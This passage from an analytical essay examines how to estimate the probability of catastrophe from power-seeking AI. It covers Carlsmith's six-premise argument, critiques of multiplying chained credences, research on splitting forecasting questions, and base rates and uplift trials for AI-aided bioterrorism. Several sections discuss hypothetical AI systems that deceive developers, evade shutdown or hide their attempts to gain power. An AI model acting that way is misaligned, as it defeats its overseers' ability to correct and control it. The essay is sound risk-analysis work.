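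The median reviewer's total is between 2 and 3.5 percent, a little below Carlsmith's. Some totals differ from the product of the six credences. Kokotajlo's credences multiply to 44 percent, but he gave 65 percent overall, and one of his objections was that long chains of premises are misleading.

The product of Kokotajlo's probabilities is about 108 times Garfinkel's. Alignment difficulty accounts for a factor of 5, disempowerment for 3.2, timelines for 2.6, and the other three premises together for the remaining 2.6. Garfinkel thought developers might find it easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power. Kokotajlo expected advanced AI by about 2030 and doubted that governments and companies would respond well to warnings.

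Thorstad's estimate is extremely low almost entirely because of two premises, alignment difficulty and disempowerment. If he had used Carlsmith's 40 percent for both, his estimate would have been 0.7 percent, which is 32,000 times higher.

Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both estimated 2 percent, for almost opposite reasons. Wallace doubted that anyone would build APS systems by 2070, but expected serious failures if they did and alignment proved hard. The anonymous reviewer was fairly sure that the systems would be built and would be hard to align, but thought that warning shots and the response to them would prevent a trillion-dollar failure. A breakthrough in AI capabilities should therefore raise Wallace's estimate much more than the anonymous reviewer's.

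The superforecasters gave the first three premises a higher combined probability than Carlsmith did, and the last three a much lower one. Their credences for timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty multiply to 42 percent, twice his figure. Their credences for the last three multiply to 0.5 percent, compared with his 25 percent. The biggest difference is over disempowerment, to which they gave 5 percent and he gave 40 percent.

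The superforecasters' six figures multiply to 0.2 percent, but their total was 1 percent. A gap like this can appear when an organiser combines a group's answers to each question separately. If the people who give high answers to one question also tend to give high answers to the others, their totals can raise the group's total above the product of its six figures. The superforecasters also gave a 6 percent chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control artificial general intelligence by 2200, assuming someone builds it by 2070.

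Carlsmith said the superforecasters had changed his view only somewhat, because their written arguments had not persuaded him, their record is less proven on questions about the distant future, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less than he does.

Some of the disagreement over the last premise is about values. Aschenbrenner gave it 50 percent because he thought AI systems that escaped correction would probably have only subtly wrong values, and perhaps better ones than humans have. Better forecasting would not settle whether a future controlled by such systems would be bad.

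### The multiple-stage objection

Several critics think the form of the argument makes its answer too low. Yudkowsky describes the general mistake in *the multiple stage fallacy*, using a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver as an example. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50 percent chance of passing each one and a 2 percent chance of winning. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's method implied a 25 percent chance that he would pass the last two, but the probability on prediction markets was 74 percent.

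Yudkowsky admits that a forecast of 2 percent can be reasonable even if the event happens. But the markets' 74 percent requires probabilities like 90 and 80 percent for the remaining stages, and he thinks most forecasters would have considered such numbers overconfident. People tend to choose probabilities near the middle of the scale, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by adding stages, and a sceptic has a motive to do so.

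Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied this objection to Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. A forecaster who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will put each step near 50 percent, so a chain of n steps will give about 1 in 2ⁿ. Six steps give 1.6 percent and three give 12.5 percent. Soares worried that Carlsmith's 5 percent, which lies between the two, mostly reflects the method. Four of Carlsmith's six credences are well above 50 percent, so he was not choosing the middle each time, but smaller errors would still distort the result.

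If all six inputs in a chain are a fifth too low, the product is 0.8⁶, or 26 percent of its true value. Carlsmith's 95 percent for the last premise can't be a fifth too low, because the true value would then be above 100 percent, but if the other five were, the correct total would be 15.7 percent instead of 5.1. If all six inputs were a fifth too high, the product would be 1.2⁶, or about three times its true value, and the correct total would be 1.7 percent.

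The reviewers' answers suggest that shared errors are a real danger. The five who put alignment difficulty at 70 percent or more all put disempowerment at 64 percent or more. Of the five who put alignment difficulty at 50 percent or less, only Wallace put disempowerment above 50 percent. A general outlook, such as confidence in institutions or a belief that technology changes suddenly, may be influencing several of a reviewer's answers.

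Conditioning is the other difficulty. Yudkowsky argues that people adjust too little when they only imagine learning that the earlier premises have come true. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose there is an even chance that governments and companies are competent at handling AI. If they are, the chance of trillion-dollar failures is 40 percent, and the chance that such failures grow into full disempowerment is 15 percent. If they are not, those chances are 90 and 65 percent.

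The averages are 65 and 40 percent, the same as Carlsmith's credences, and they multiply to 26 percent. But the true chance that both happen is

0.5 × (0.40 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.65) = 0.32, or 32 percent

Disempowerment is more likely given trillion-dollar failures, because those failures happen mostly when the people in charge are incompetent, and incompetent people are also likely to let the failures grow. A forecaster who had conditioned properly would have put disempowerment at about 50 percent instead of 40, which would raise Carlsmith's total from 5.1 to 6.4 percent. Carlsmith did intend his 40 percent as a conditional probability, but he told Soares that he had been thinking of revising it to reflect a stronger link between the two premises.

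Critics also object that the chain leaves out other routes to the same catastrophe. Someone might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive. Carlsmith agrees that the product of his six probabilities is a lower bound for catastrophes from power-seeking AI and suggests adding one or two percentage points. Soares thought the missing routes and the method's other faults made the estimate much too low.

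Lifland also objected that the chain leads readers to ask whether a particular AI system will disempower humanity, when safety requires that no developer anywhere releases a system that could. If 20 developers each had an independent 5 percent chance of releasing one, the chance that at least one did would be 64 percent. He compared the task to a strategy board game, in which good players think about positions from which they can expect to win. On this view, analysts should estimate the chance of reaching a state in which catastrophe has become very unlikely. Carlsmith agreed that such a state matters, but thought estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other risks, including misuse of AI that works as intended.

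### Replies to the objection

Carlsmith's main reply is that some events do require many things to happen. His example is a prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. A forecaster should split that prediction into its parts, because a single overall guess would hide how many things must happen for it to come true. He accepts that a common factor can drive several premises, and he thinks that factor should then be made a separate premise.

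Carlsmith also offered a version with only three premises: APS systems become possible (65 percent), alignment is difficult in the sense above (35 percent), and the deployed systems cause an existential catastrophe (20 percent). The product is again about 5 percent. This is a weak test of whether the number of premises affects the total, because he already knew his first answer and tried to keep his numbers consistent. Soares's answers differed modestly, giving 77 percent with three premises and 69 percent with six. He chose his six probabilities quickly, to see whether the longer list would lower his total.

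Other ways of dividing the argument are also reasonable. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) uses claims close to Carlsmith's but lists situational awareness as a separate precondition, meaning that an AI system knows that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use. Carlsmith's definition of APS systems includes only a related kind of awareness, about power.

Soares wanted forecasters to write a chain of premises for survival too, and then reconcile the two answers. He did not think that using fewer premises would solve the problem. In his example of a survival chain, humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare (50 percent), alignment is fairly easy (75 percent), and researchers approach it seriously and competently (60 percent). Multiplying these gives a 22.5 percent chance of survival and a 77.5 percent chance of catastrophe.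 Soares said that these were not his own numbers.

Carlsmith answered that humanity might survive even if not all three conditions were met. If it had a 40 percent chance of surviving in those cases, its total chance of survival would rise from 22.5 to 53.5 percent. The survival chain is therefore open to the same complaint as his own, because it leaves out some of the ways its outcome could happen.

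A list of alternative causes can bias an estimate upwards. *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes this as the mirror image of Yudkowsky's fallacy. If a writer names six independent routes to catastrophe and gives each a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one is 47 percent. Long lists of steps or routes are not wrong in themselves, but small errors in them add up in one direction.

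Yudkowsky criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the probability that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman replied that he had conditioned each step on the earlier ones and had left out other routes because he thought them much less likely. He also asked to see more examples of people using the method before anyone called it a fallacy. His request is fair, because Silver's forecast is a single case and shows little about how often such chains go wrong.

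### The case that the credences are too high

Other reviewers thought Carlsmith was too pessimistic. Aschenbrenner expected people to be able to correct misbehaving systems fairly easily, unless AI improved very suddenly or many systems deceived their developers together. He reasoned that many competing groups would hold power, and that defenders could limit access to computing hardware and would have help from other AI systems.

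*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives a longer argument against the premises about alignment difficulty and high-impact failures. Both premises rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for a wide range of goals. Thorstad separates three claims that writers often treat as one: power would help many agents achieve their goals, many agents will therefore pursue it, and they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, which is much stronger than the first. For example, money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

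For the same reason, he argues, it isn't enough to show that AI systems will be somewhat misaligned. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. The argument holds only if systems care so little about human disempowerment, or so much about something else, that they would disempower humans to achieve their goals.

Researchers have documented many systems that learned the wrong goal. One was meant to keep tomatoes watered but was rewarded for having few unwatered tomatoes in view, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they opened. Thorstad replies that many such examples involve very simple systems and that none comes close to the scale the argument requires. Language models understand much more about what people want. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent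 computer told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect every living human with tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave moral reasons.

This exchange is good evidence that the model can recognise a terrible plan, but weaker evidence about how a more capable system would act if it had real power. Thorstad notes that a system which wanted to disempower humanity would have no reason to say so. His conclusion is also too limited, on its own, to support the credence of 0.1 percent he gave as a reviewer. Showing that the leading arguments fail to establish a premise removes reasons to believe it, but a credence that low requires strong positive reasons to think that alignment will be easy.

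### What the evidence of 2025 and 2026 changes

Recent progress most clearly raises the probability of the premises about timelines and incentives. By late 2025, Carlsmith was describing AI agents as "increasingly dangerous and superhuman" and writing that companies were trying to build superintelligence under unprecedented commercial and geopolitical pressure. If both premises became certain and his other 2021 credences stayed the same, his total would rise from 5.1 to 9.9 percent. For the total to go much higher, he would have to change his mind about alignment or about how people respond to failures.

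The same news would affect the reviewers very differently. Becoming certain of the timelines premise alone would raise Wallace's product from about 2 to 17 percent, but Garfinkel's only from 0.4 to 1.4 percent. In a 2023 essay, Carlsmith explains that people can sometimes expect to become more worried in this way before they learn whether the danger is real. But a person with consistent credences should never think it more than 50 percent likely that a given credence will later double.

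Recent evidence on the difficulty of alignment is mixed. Thorstad argues that language models' grasp of moral reasons makes some older stories about literal-minded machines less plausible. But in 2025 Carlsmith wrote that no company had an adequate plan for making superintelligence safe. The best plan he knew of was to be lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem, and working through it in detail had made him more pessimistic. Both writers are interpreting the evidence, and neither measures how hard alignment is.

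The effect of warning shots is harder to work out, because one incident can make one premise more likely and another less likely. If an AI system is caught lying to its developers or breaking out of a test environment, alignment looks harder, but people also have a chance to respond before a larger failure. Soares expected them to waste that chance. He called the coronavirus pandemic a 10-trillion-dollar warning shot and predicted that governments would still not stop dangerous research on viruses. Carlsmith pointed to the strong reactions to the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. He thought an AI attack that killed 50 million people could lead to research bans and intense international cooperation. Soares agreed that it might, but doubted that a system able to do so much damage would stop short of killing everyone.

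A lack of incidents would not be very reassuring either. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to be better at predicting whether people would detect an attempt to gain power, so visible failures could become rarer even if the systems were no safer.

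## Deciding how finely to split the question

Carlsmith could state the same argument in three premises or six, and if people's credences were perfectly consistent, the final probability would be the same. In practice, people give different answers when an analyst divides a question differently. Splitting a question can add errors, but it can also remove them if people answer the smaller questions better than the large one.

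### How a diagram changes people's answers

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment that the same three psychologists published in 1978. College students divided every 100 starting failures among the causes in a fault tree for a car that won't start. The full tree had six named causes (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition, engine and mischief) and a category for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the named causes missing. They should have moved the share of the missing causes into "other", but they moved only a small part of it. Professional mechanics with about 15 years of experience made the same mistake.

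| Group | People | Causes removed | Share given to "other" | Share expected from the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 29 | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | 26 | Battery, fuel system, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics | 16 | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The last column comes from the answers of 93 students and 13 mechanics who saw the full tree, not from records of real breakdowns. The experiment therefore shows that the answers were inconsistent, but not which ones were wrong. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students, though the mechanics did somewhat better. They moved 41 percent of the missing share into "other", compared with 16 percent for students who saw the same tree. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* describes a similar pattern, in which people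 who knew more about a subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully.

One explanation is that people judge a cause by how easily it comes to mind, and a diagram brings some causes to mind and not others. *Where Is the Fault in Fault Trees* (1994) tested this explanation against two others and concluded that this tendency is a broad threat to estimates of likelihood. It also found that uncertainty about which category a cause belongs to can make the problem worse.

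An expert who sees one branch for misuse and one for loss of control will probably give too little probability to the leak term, which covers all other causes of an AI catastrophe. In the car experiment, the three groups gave "other" between 30 and 49 percent of the share it should have had. An analyst could ask experts to list their own causes before showing them the diagram, although they may still miss some.

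Causes that appear in a diagram can get too much probability. According to *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994), people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. They usually give a higher probability to "death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" than to "death from an accident", although both descriptions cover the same deaths. Psychologists call listing the cases in this way unpacking. Unpacking the alternatives to an event lowers the probability that people give to the event itself.

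Experience does not remove the effect. In one experiment, 32 men who had planned searches for missing people estimated the chance that a fictional lost person had left the search area. Those who first considered five ways the person could have left gave a higher probability than those who first considered ways the person could still be inside. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein also found, in *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted 2012), that people thought a branch more important when they saw it as two branches.

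An analyst can raise an estimate of AI risk without adding evidence. Suppose a diagram lists eight ways for AI to cause a catastrophe and has one box for "people respond in time". Experts will tend to give a higher probability of catastrophe than they would if the diagram had one box for the danger and eight for possible responses. Dividing dangers and responses in similar detail should reduce this bias, although nobody can say exactly what counts as equal detail.

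People make a different mistake when they estimate the chance that several events will all happen. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, asked people for the probability that three independent events would all occur. If each event has a 50 percent chance, the correct answer is 12.5 percent. The answer can never be higher than the probability of the least likely event, but fewer than half of the respondents consistently kept to that limit. As a group, they greatly overestimated the chance of all three.

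Splitting would remove that mistake, because the analyst would do the multiplication. But it wouldn't answer the multiple-stage objection to Carlsmith's chain, because people would still have to judge each premise as if the earlier ones had come true.

### When smaller questions give better answers

Researchers need questions with known answers to test whether splitting makes answers more accurate. For *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and asked them to estimate quantities such as the number of car accidents in the United States each year. They randomly assigned each person either to estimate the quantities directly or to estimate several parts of each, which the researchers then multiplied. They measured accuracy by an error ratio, which is 1 for a perfect answer and 10 for an answer that is ten times too high or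 too low.

| Quantity | Correct answer | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
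| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| World wheat production, in bushels | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six large quantities and worsened them for three of the four small ones. The differences for shoes and trousers were small enough to be chance. MacGregor and Armstrong describe the typical gain for large quantities as about 20-fold, but they calculated it by subtracting one error ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives a smaller but still substantial median improvement of about fourfold.

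They had expected this pattern, arguing that splitting should help when three conditions hold: the target is hard to estimate, the parts are easier to estimate than the target, and the errors in the parts do not all go in the same direction. The wheat question met these conditions, but the question about Argentine immigrants did not, because people's answers to each part varied as widely as their direct answers to the whole. Some participants also didn't know one of the parts, the population of the United States, which an analyst could have looked up.

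Splitting the question did little to make people aware of their errors. Those who answered directly expected 39 percent of their answers to be within 10 percent of the truth, but only 11 percent were. For those who answered in parts, the figures were 33 percent and 9 percent.

It is unclear how far these results apply to AI. The number of attempted cyberattacks and the damage in dollars are the kind of large, unfamiliar quantities that splitting helped people estimate, but a 5 or 10 percent chance of catastrophe is not extreme in this sense. MacGregor and Armstrong expected people to have similar trouble with tiny numbers, such as one in 10 million, but the only extreme quantities they tested were large.

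Research on probabilities is more directly relevant. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, 1996) describes two experiments in which graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions. They gave some probabilities directly. For others, they considered a related event B, and the researchers calculated the probability of the target event A from three answers:

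P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B)

The students answered the questionnaire more than once so that the researchers could check how consistent their answers were. The researchers measured accuracy with a quadratic score, which penalises a forecaster by the square of the gap between the stated probability and the truth. The calculated probabilities were more consistent and more accurate than the direct ones.

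This is good evidence that splitting can improve estimates of probabilities as well as quantities. But the questions had known answers, and the researchers chose the related events. An analyst of AI catastrophe has to choose the related events herself, and a bad choice could cancel the benefit.

### The break-even condition

Splitting a question makes the estimate more accurate only if the combined error of the inputs is smaller than the error of a direct answer. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer, 1988) gives a formula that calculates the random error of a split estimate from the properties of its parts.

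A simple version shows how this works for the equation above. Write q for P(B), a for P(A given B) and b for P(A given not B). If the three answers have independent errors with standard deviations σ_q, σ_a and σ_b, the variance of the calculated probability is

q²σ_a² + (1 − q)²σ_b² + (a − b)²σ_q² + σ_q²(σ_a² + σ_b²)

Suppose B has a 50 percent chance, and A has a 30 percent chance if B happens and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. The probability of A is then 20 percent. If people typically miss by 10 percentage points on every question, including a direct estimate of A, the figure calculated from the other three estimates typically misses by 7.5 points. It misses by less because the errors in the two conditional estimates for A partly cancel when the analyst averages them.

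Suppose A has a 90 percent chance if B happens and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. The calculated answer then has a typical error of 10.8 points, slightly worse than asking directly. A depends so heavily on B that an error in B's probability outweighs the benefit of averaging. The benefit also disappears if the same outlook affects both conditional answers. In the first example, if a person always makes the same error in a and b, the typical error rises from 7.5 to 10.2 points.

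Each extra factor adds error, because multiplying has no such averaging effect. Suppose a direct estimate is typically wrong by a factor of 5, where "typically" means one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale. The table shows how accurate each input must be, by the same measure, for the product to do equally well.

| Number of inputs multiplied | Largest typical error per input, if errors are independent | Largest typical error per input, if all errors are the same |
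|---|---|---|
| 2 | Factor of 3.1 | Factor of 2.2 |
| 3 | Factor of 2.5 | Factor of 1.7 |
| 6 | Factor of 1.9 | Factor of 1.3 |
| 10 | Factor of 1.7 | Factor of 1.2 |

If three inputs are each wrong by an independent factor of 2, their product is typically wrong by a factor of 3.3, and splitting the question is more accurate than asking it directly. If each is wrong by a factor of 3, the product is typically wrong by a factor of 6.7, and asking directly is better. For splitting to help with six inputs, each has to be considerably more accurate than with three. If the six errors are fully shared, each input must be accurate to within a factor of 1.3, and few people could estimate every premise about advanced AI that closely.

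The formula also treats the error of each answer as fixed, but it changes as the questions get narrower. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) criticises earlier analyses for assuming that people estimate the parts equally well however many there are. Under more realistic assumptions, splitting is never worthwhile in some cases, always worthwhile in others, and in others still helps only near a best number of parts. The analyst can't tell which case applies without some idea of how accurate the answers are, and for events that have never happened there are no results to check them against.

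### Narrow questions or one direct question

These results leave room for disagreement about AI, and in 2026 a critic challenged SaferAI, which published *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. To estimate the damage from AI-aided cyberattacks, SaferAI asks experts about one stage of an attack at a time. A typical question is how likely a certain kind of attacker, helped by an AI system of a given ability, is to break into a certain kind of target. The critic thought SaferAI would get a better answer by showing cybersecurity experts the AI system and asking how much damage it would cause in a year.

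The critic's main reason was that a rigid model leaves out considerations that could each change the result enormously. If attacks become very profitable, many more people may attempt them. Defenders who lose too much money will improve their defences, and governments may step in if the damage becomes severe. AI could also help software companies find their own flaws before attackers do. Experts can account for all of this when they estimate total damage, but a model that multiplies fixed numbers of attackers, attempts and successes can't.

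SaferAI's modellers replied that experts in their workshops had found narrow questions easier to reason about and had agreed on them more readily. They also pointed to older research, including experiments by Kleinmuntz and colleagues. They accepted that the fixed structure of their models was probably the biggest weakness, but doubted that experts could keep track of so many interactions in their heads.

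The critic did not think easier agreement was an advantage. If experts agree on the narrow facts but disagree about total damage, they must disagree about how the facts fit together, and the modeller's choice of structure hides this. Suppose two experts both expect 100 attacks a year, a 5 percent success rate and $2 million of damage per success. The model multiplies these to get $10 million a year. But the first expert thinks early successes will double the number of attacks, raising the damage to $20 million. The second thinks they will prompt better defences that halve the success rate, cutting it to $5 million. The experts' totals differ by a factor of four, even though they gave the same answers to the narrow questions.

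SaferAI's modellers had another explanation for such disagreements. Experts often interpret even narrow questions differently, so those who estimate total damage may be imagining different scenarios. Narrow questions make it easier to get everyone to consider the same scenario. But the *Methodology* warns that experts may imagine different mechanisms for each small step, and their combined answers may then describe no coherent scenario. It notes that when experts estimate a larger step, they at least all estimate the same outcome. Even after splitting a question, the analyst therefore has to check that experts have the same events in mind by asking them to explain their answers.

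The critic's objection adds a term to the break-even condition, because errors in the model's structure count as well as errors in its inputs. In the earlier example, the product of three inputs was typically wrong by a factor of 3.3, compared with a factor of 5 for a direct estimate. If the model also leaves out something that typically changes the result by an independent factor of 3, the total error rises to a factor of 5.1, slightly worse than the direct estimate.

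Neither side had tested its claim. SaferAI had not compared the two methods on the same risk, because it lacked the time and the money to pay more cybersecurity experts, and the critic was guessing what such a comparison would show. A fair test would randomly assign similar experts to one method or the other, ask both groups to forecast damage over the next year, and compare their forecasts with what happened. Such a test is possible for common kinds of cyberattack but not for human extinction. Even for cyberattacks, it would be hard to establish how much of the damage was due to AI.

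Besides accuracy, SaferAI also wanted to learn which stage of an attack AI makes easier and which defence would reduce the damage most, which a direct estimate of $10 million doesn't show. The critic agreed that experts should explain their forecasts, perhaps with their own models, but wanted the answers to narrow questions to inform a judgement about the total rather than determine it.

The two methods can be combined, and SaferAI hoped to use direct estimates to check its detailed models. An analyst could ask experts for direct estimates first, before the diagram influences them, and then ask them to estimate the parts. If the two totals differ by a factor of ten, the experts can look for a missing cause or an inconsistent answer. Averaging the totals would be less informative, but MacGregor and Armstrong describe an earlier study in which people who had estimated a quantity by two methods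 usually settled on a figure between the results.

### Choosing questions by how much they would move the estimate

In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute proposed a method called a conditional tree for choosing which smaller questions to ask. The forecaster looks for events whose outcome would greatly change the estimate of the final event, then for further questions that would matter most after each outcome.

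Suppose a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and is considering three questions. All the numbers here are invented.

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Estimate after "yes" | Estimate after "no" | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will an AI system evade its developers' attempts to shut it down by 2030? | 20% | 30% | 5% | 8 points |
| Will a major country require licences for the most capable AI systems by 2030? | 50% | 8% | 12% | 2 points |
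| Will an AI accident kill 100,000 people by 2028? | 1% | 60% | 9.5% | 1 point |

The average change weights the size of each possible change by its probability. For the first question, it is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 percentage points. The accident would change the forecaster's estimate the most, but it is so unlikely that asking about it is the least useful of the three questions. In each row, the probability-weighted average of the two possible estimates is 10 percent, as it must be if the forecaster's credences are consistent.

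The next question depends on the answer to the first. If an AI system has evaded shutdown, the forecaster might ask whether governments will halt further development within a year. Suppose the chance of a halt is even, and the forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe at 10 percent with a halt and 50 percent without one. The answer would then move the estimate by 20 points. The forecaster has only a 20 percent chance of reaching that branch, so the question is expected to move today's estimate by 4 points, which is more than the question about licences would. If no system evades shutdown, a question about an emergency halt would probably matter much less, and the forecaster can leave it out of the tree.

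These questions, like the arrows in the MTAIR map, don't have to concern causes of the catastrophe, so a conditional tree can't replace a causal model for predicting what a policy would do. The tree's ranking of the questions also depends on the forecaster's conditional estimates. For example, someone who thinks test results reveal little about how AI systems will behave would give the first question a much lower value.

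### When to stop

An analyst can decide whether to split a node further by checking a few conditions. Several come from the *Methodology*, and the others follow from the experiments and the arithmetic above.

- Stop if records already show how often the event happens. Splitting it would replace a count with guesses about how it comes about.
- Stop if the smaller questions are no easier. MacGregor and Armstrong suggest a trial in which people answer both ways, and recommend the direct question if their direct answers vary less. People can agree and still be wrong, so this is only a rough check.
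- Stop if better answers would barely change the total. A step with a 95 percent chance can raise the product by only about 5 percent, even if it turns out to be certain.
- Leave out steps that are not necessary for the outcome, and steps that could fail only for reasons the model has already counted.
- Avoid a split that makes the parts depend heavily on one another, unless someone can estimate the dependence.
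- Continue if one node combines different effects of AI. The number of attackers and the number of attempts by each are worth separating, because AI could attract new attackers and also let existing ones work faster.

In the two-branch model of mass deaths, for example, the first input, the number of serious attempts at mass killing, can remain a single estimate if records of past attempts provide a reasonable starting point. It makes more sense to split the chance that an attack succeeds with AI, because developers test particular skills, and each test could inform the estimate for one stage of the attack.

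The chance that an AI system's goals conflict with its developers' intentions is harder to estimate. The analyst has no count to work from, and experts may disagree about how training shapes goals as much as they disagree about the original question. Splitting the question could still show where they disagree, but the analyst would have little reason to expect a more accurate estimate.

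## Taking inputs from data

Once an analyst stops splitting the question, every input needs a number, but data rarely exist for exactly the right quantity. The table below sorts the ten inputs of the two-branch model of mass deaths into three grades. "Measured directly" means someone has counted or tested the quantity itself. "Measured by proxy" means someone has measured something related, and the analyst has to judge how well that measurement applies to the input.

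| Branch | Input | Grade | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Number of serious attempts at mass killing | Measured directly | Databases of past plots, which miss some |
| Misuse | Share of attackers who can use a capable AI system | Not measured | Incident records often omit AI's role |
| Misuse | Chance of success with AI | Measured by proxy | Laboratory trials of people using AI |
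| Misuse | Chance of success without AI | Measured by proxy | Control groups in those trials; past plots |
| Misuse | Chance that a successful attack kills more than 1 million | Measured by proxy | Death tolls of natural epidemics |
| Loss of control | Someone builds a system able to defeat human control | Measured by proxy | Tests of current systems' skills |
| Loss of control | Its goals conflict with its developers' intentions | Measured by proxy | Rates of misbehaviour in tests |
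| Loss of control | They deploy it anyway | Not measured | None |
| Loss of control | People fail to contain it | Not measured | None |
| Loss of control | More than 1 million people die | Not measured | Studies of how AI could physically kill people |

Even the one direct measurement covers only past attempts, while the model needs the number up to the end of 2035. Similarly, tests of current systems show which skills AI has now, but not whether anyone will build a far more capable system by then.

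### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a relevant set of past cases, called a reference class. The analyst has to choose the class, and different choices can give very different rates.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, estimates the chance that a lone attacker or very small group will start an epidemic. One of its sources is a database of terrorists' attempts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

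| Reference class | Attempts | Weapon obtained | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 581 | 263 | 45% |
| Attempts by individuals | 82 | 21 | 26% |
| Attempts to obtain biological agents | 130 | 26 | 20% |
| Attempts by individuals to obtain biological agents | 48 | 10 | 21% |

The last class is the most similar to a lone bioterrorist, but it has only 48 cases, so chance alone gives its rate a 95 percent interval of about 12 to 34 percent. The rate for the full database is more precise but less relevant. All four rates are probably too high, because people are more likely to notice a plot that succeeds than one that fails early.

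A reference class for how often people try is even harder to find. Righetti looked for past attackers with science degrees who might have chosen an epidemic virus if they could have made one, and found about two in 30 years. That is 0.01 attempts a year per million such people. Righetti also tried assuming that attempts worldwide are about as common as publicly listed American attempts to assassinate a US president, which gives about 0.1. The two estimates differ tenfold, and neither reference class is clearly right.

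Public records miss plots that the police stop quietly or that the plotters abandon. The United States has had about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or roughly 0.3 a year, but some experts told Righetti that more than 10 people a year intended to use it. Rates also change over time. Jihadist attacks in the West rose from fewer than 5 a year to more than 15 in the 2010s, so an average over several decades could be wrong for the next decade.

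### What zero past events can show

Nobody has yet caused an epidemic deliberately, as far as the public record shows. A count of zero doesn't mean that the probability is zero, but it does limit how high the probability can be. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, the 95 percent upper bound on its probability per trial is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It comes from finding the probability p at which n trials without the event would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

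(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If each of the last 50 years counts as a trial, the upper bound is 3/50, or 6 percent a year. Righetti estimates the risk at 0.15 percent a year without advanced AI help and about 1 percent with it. Fifty years without an attack are compatible with both estimates, and ruling out a risk of 0.15 percent this way would take about 2,000 such years. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* nevertheless treats the lack of recent bioweapon attacks as one of the few useful checks on models of AI risk, because in most other areas there is even less to compare a model with.

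The 50 years are relevant only if conditions have stayed roughly the same. If attackers have had capable AI for three years, only those three years are evidence about the risk with AI. The approximation fails for so few trials, and the exact bound is 63 percent a year, which rules out very little.

Laplace's rule of succession is a common way to get a best estimate rather than an upper bound. It divides the number of events plus one by the number of trials plus two. For 50 years without an event, it gives 1/52, or 1.9 percent a year. But the rule starts by treating every probability from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, which few people would believe about deliberate epidemics. With so little data, that assumption largely determines the estimate.

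### A laboratory trial of uplift

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give AI to some people at random and compare their results with the others'. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) did this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They gave 77 participants access to the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, with safety filters switched off, and gave the other 76 access to only the internet.

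For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Assessors judged the samples without knowing who had used AI.

Only 4 people with AI (5.2 percent) and 5 without it (6.6 percent) completed all three tasks. More AI users succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent, compared with 55.3 percent of those without AI), although this difference was just short of statistical significance. AI users also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The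 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so it included the possibility that AI lowered the chance of success.

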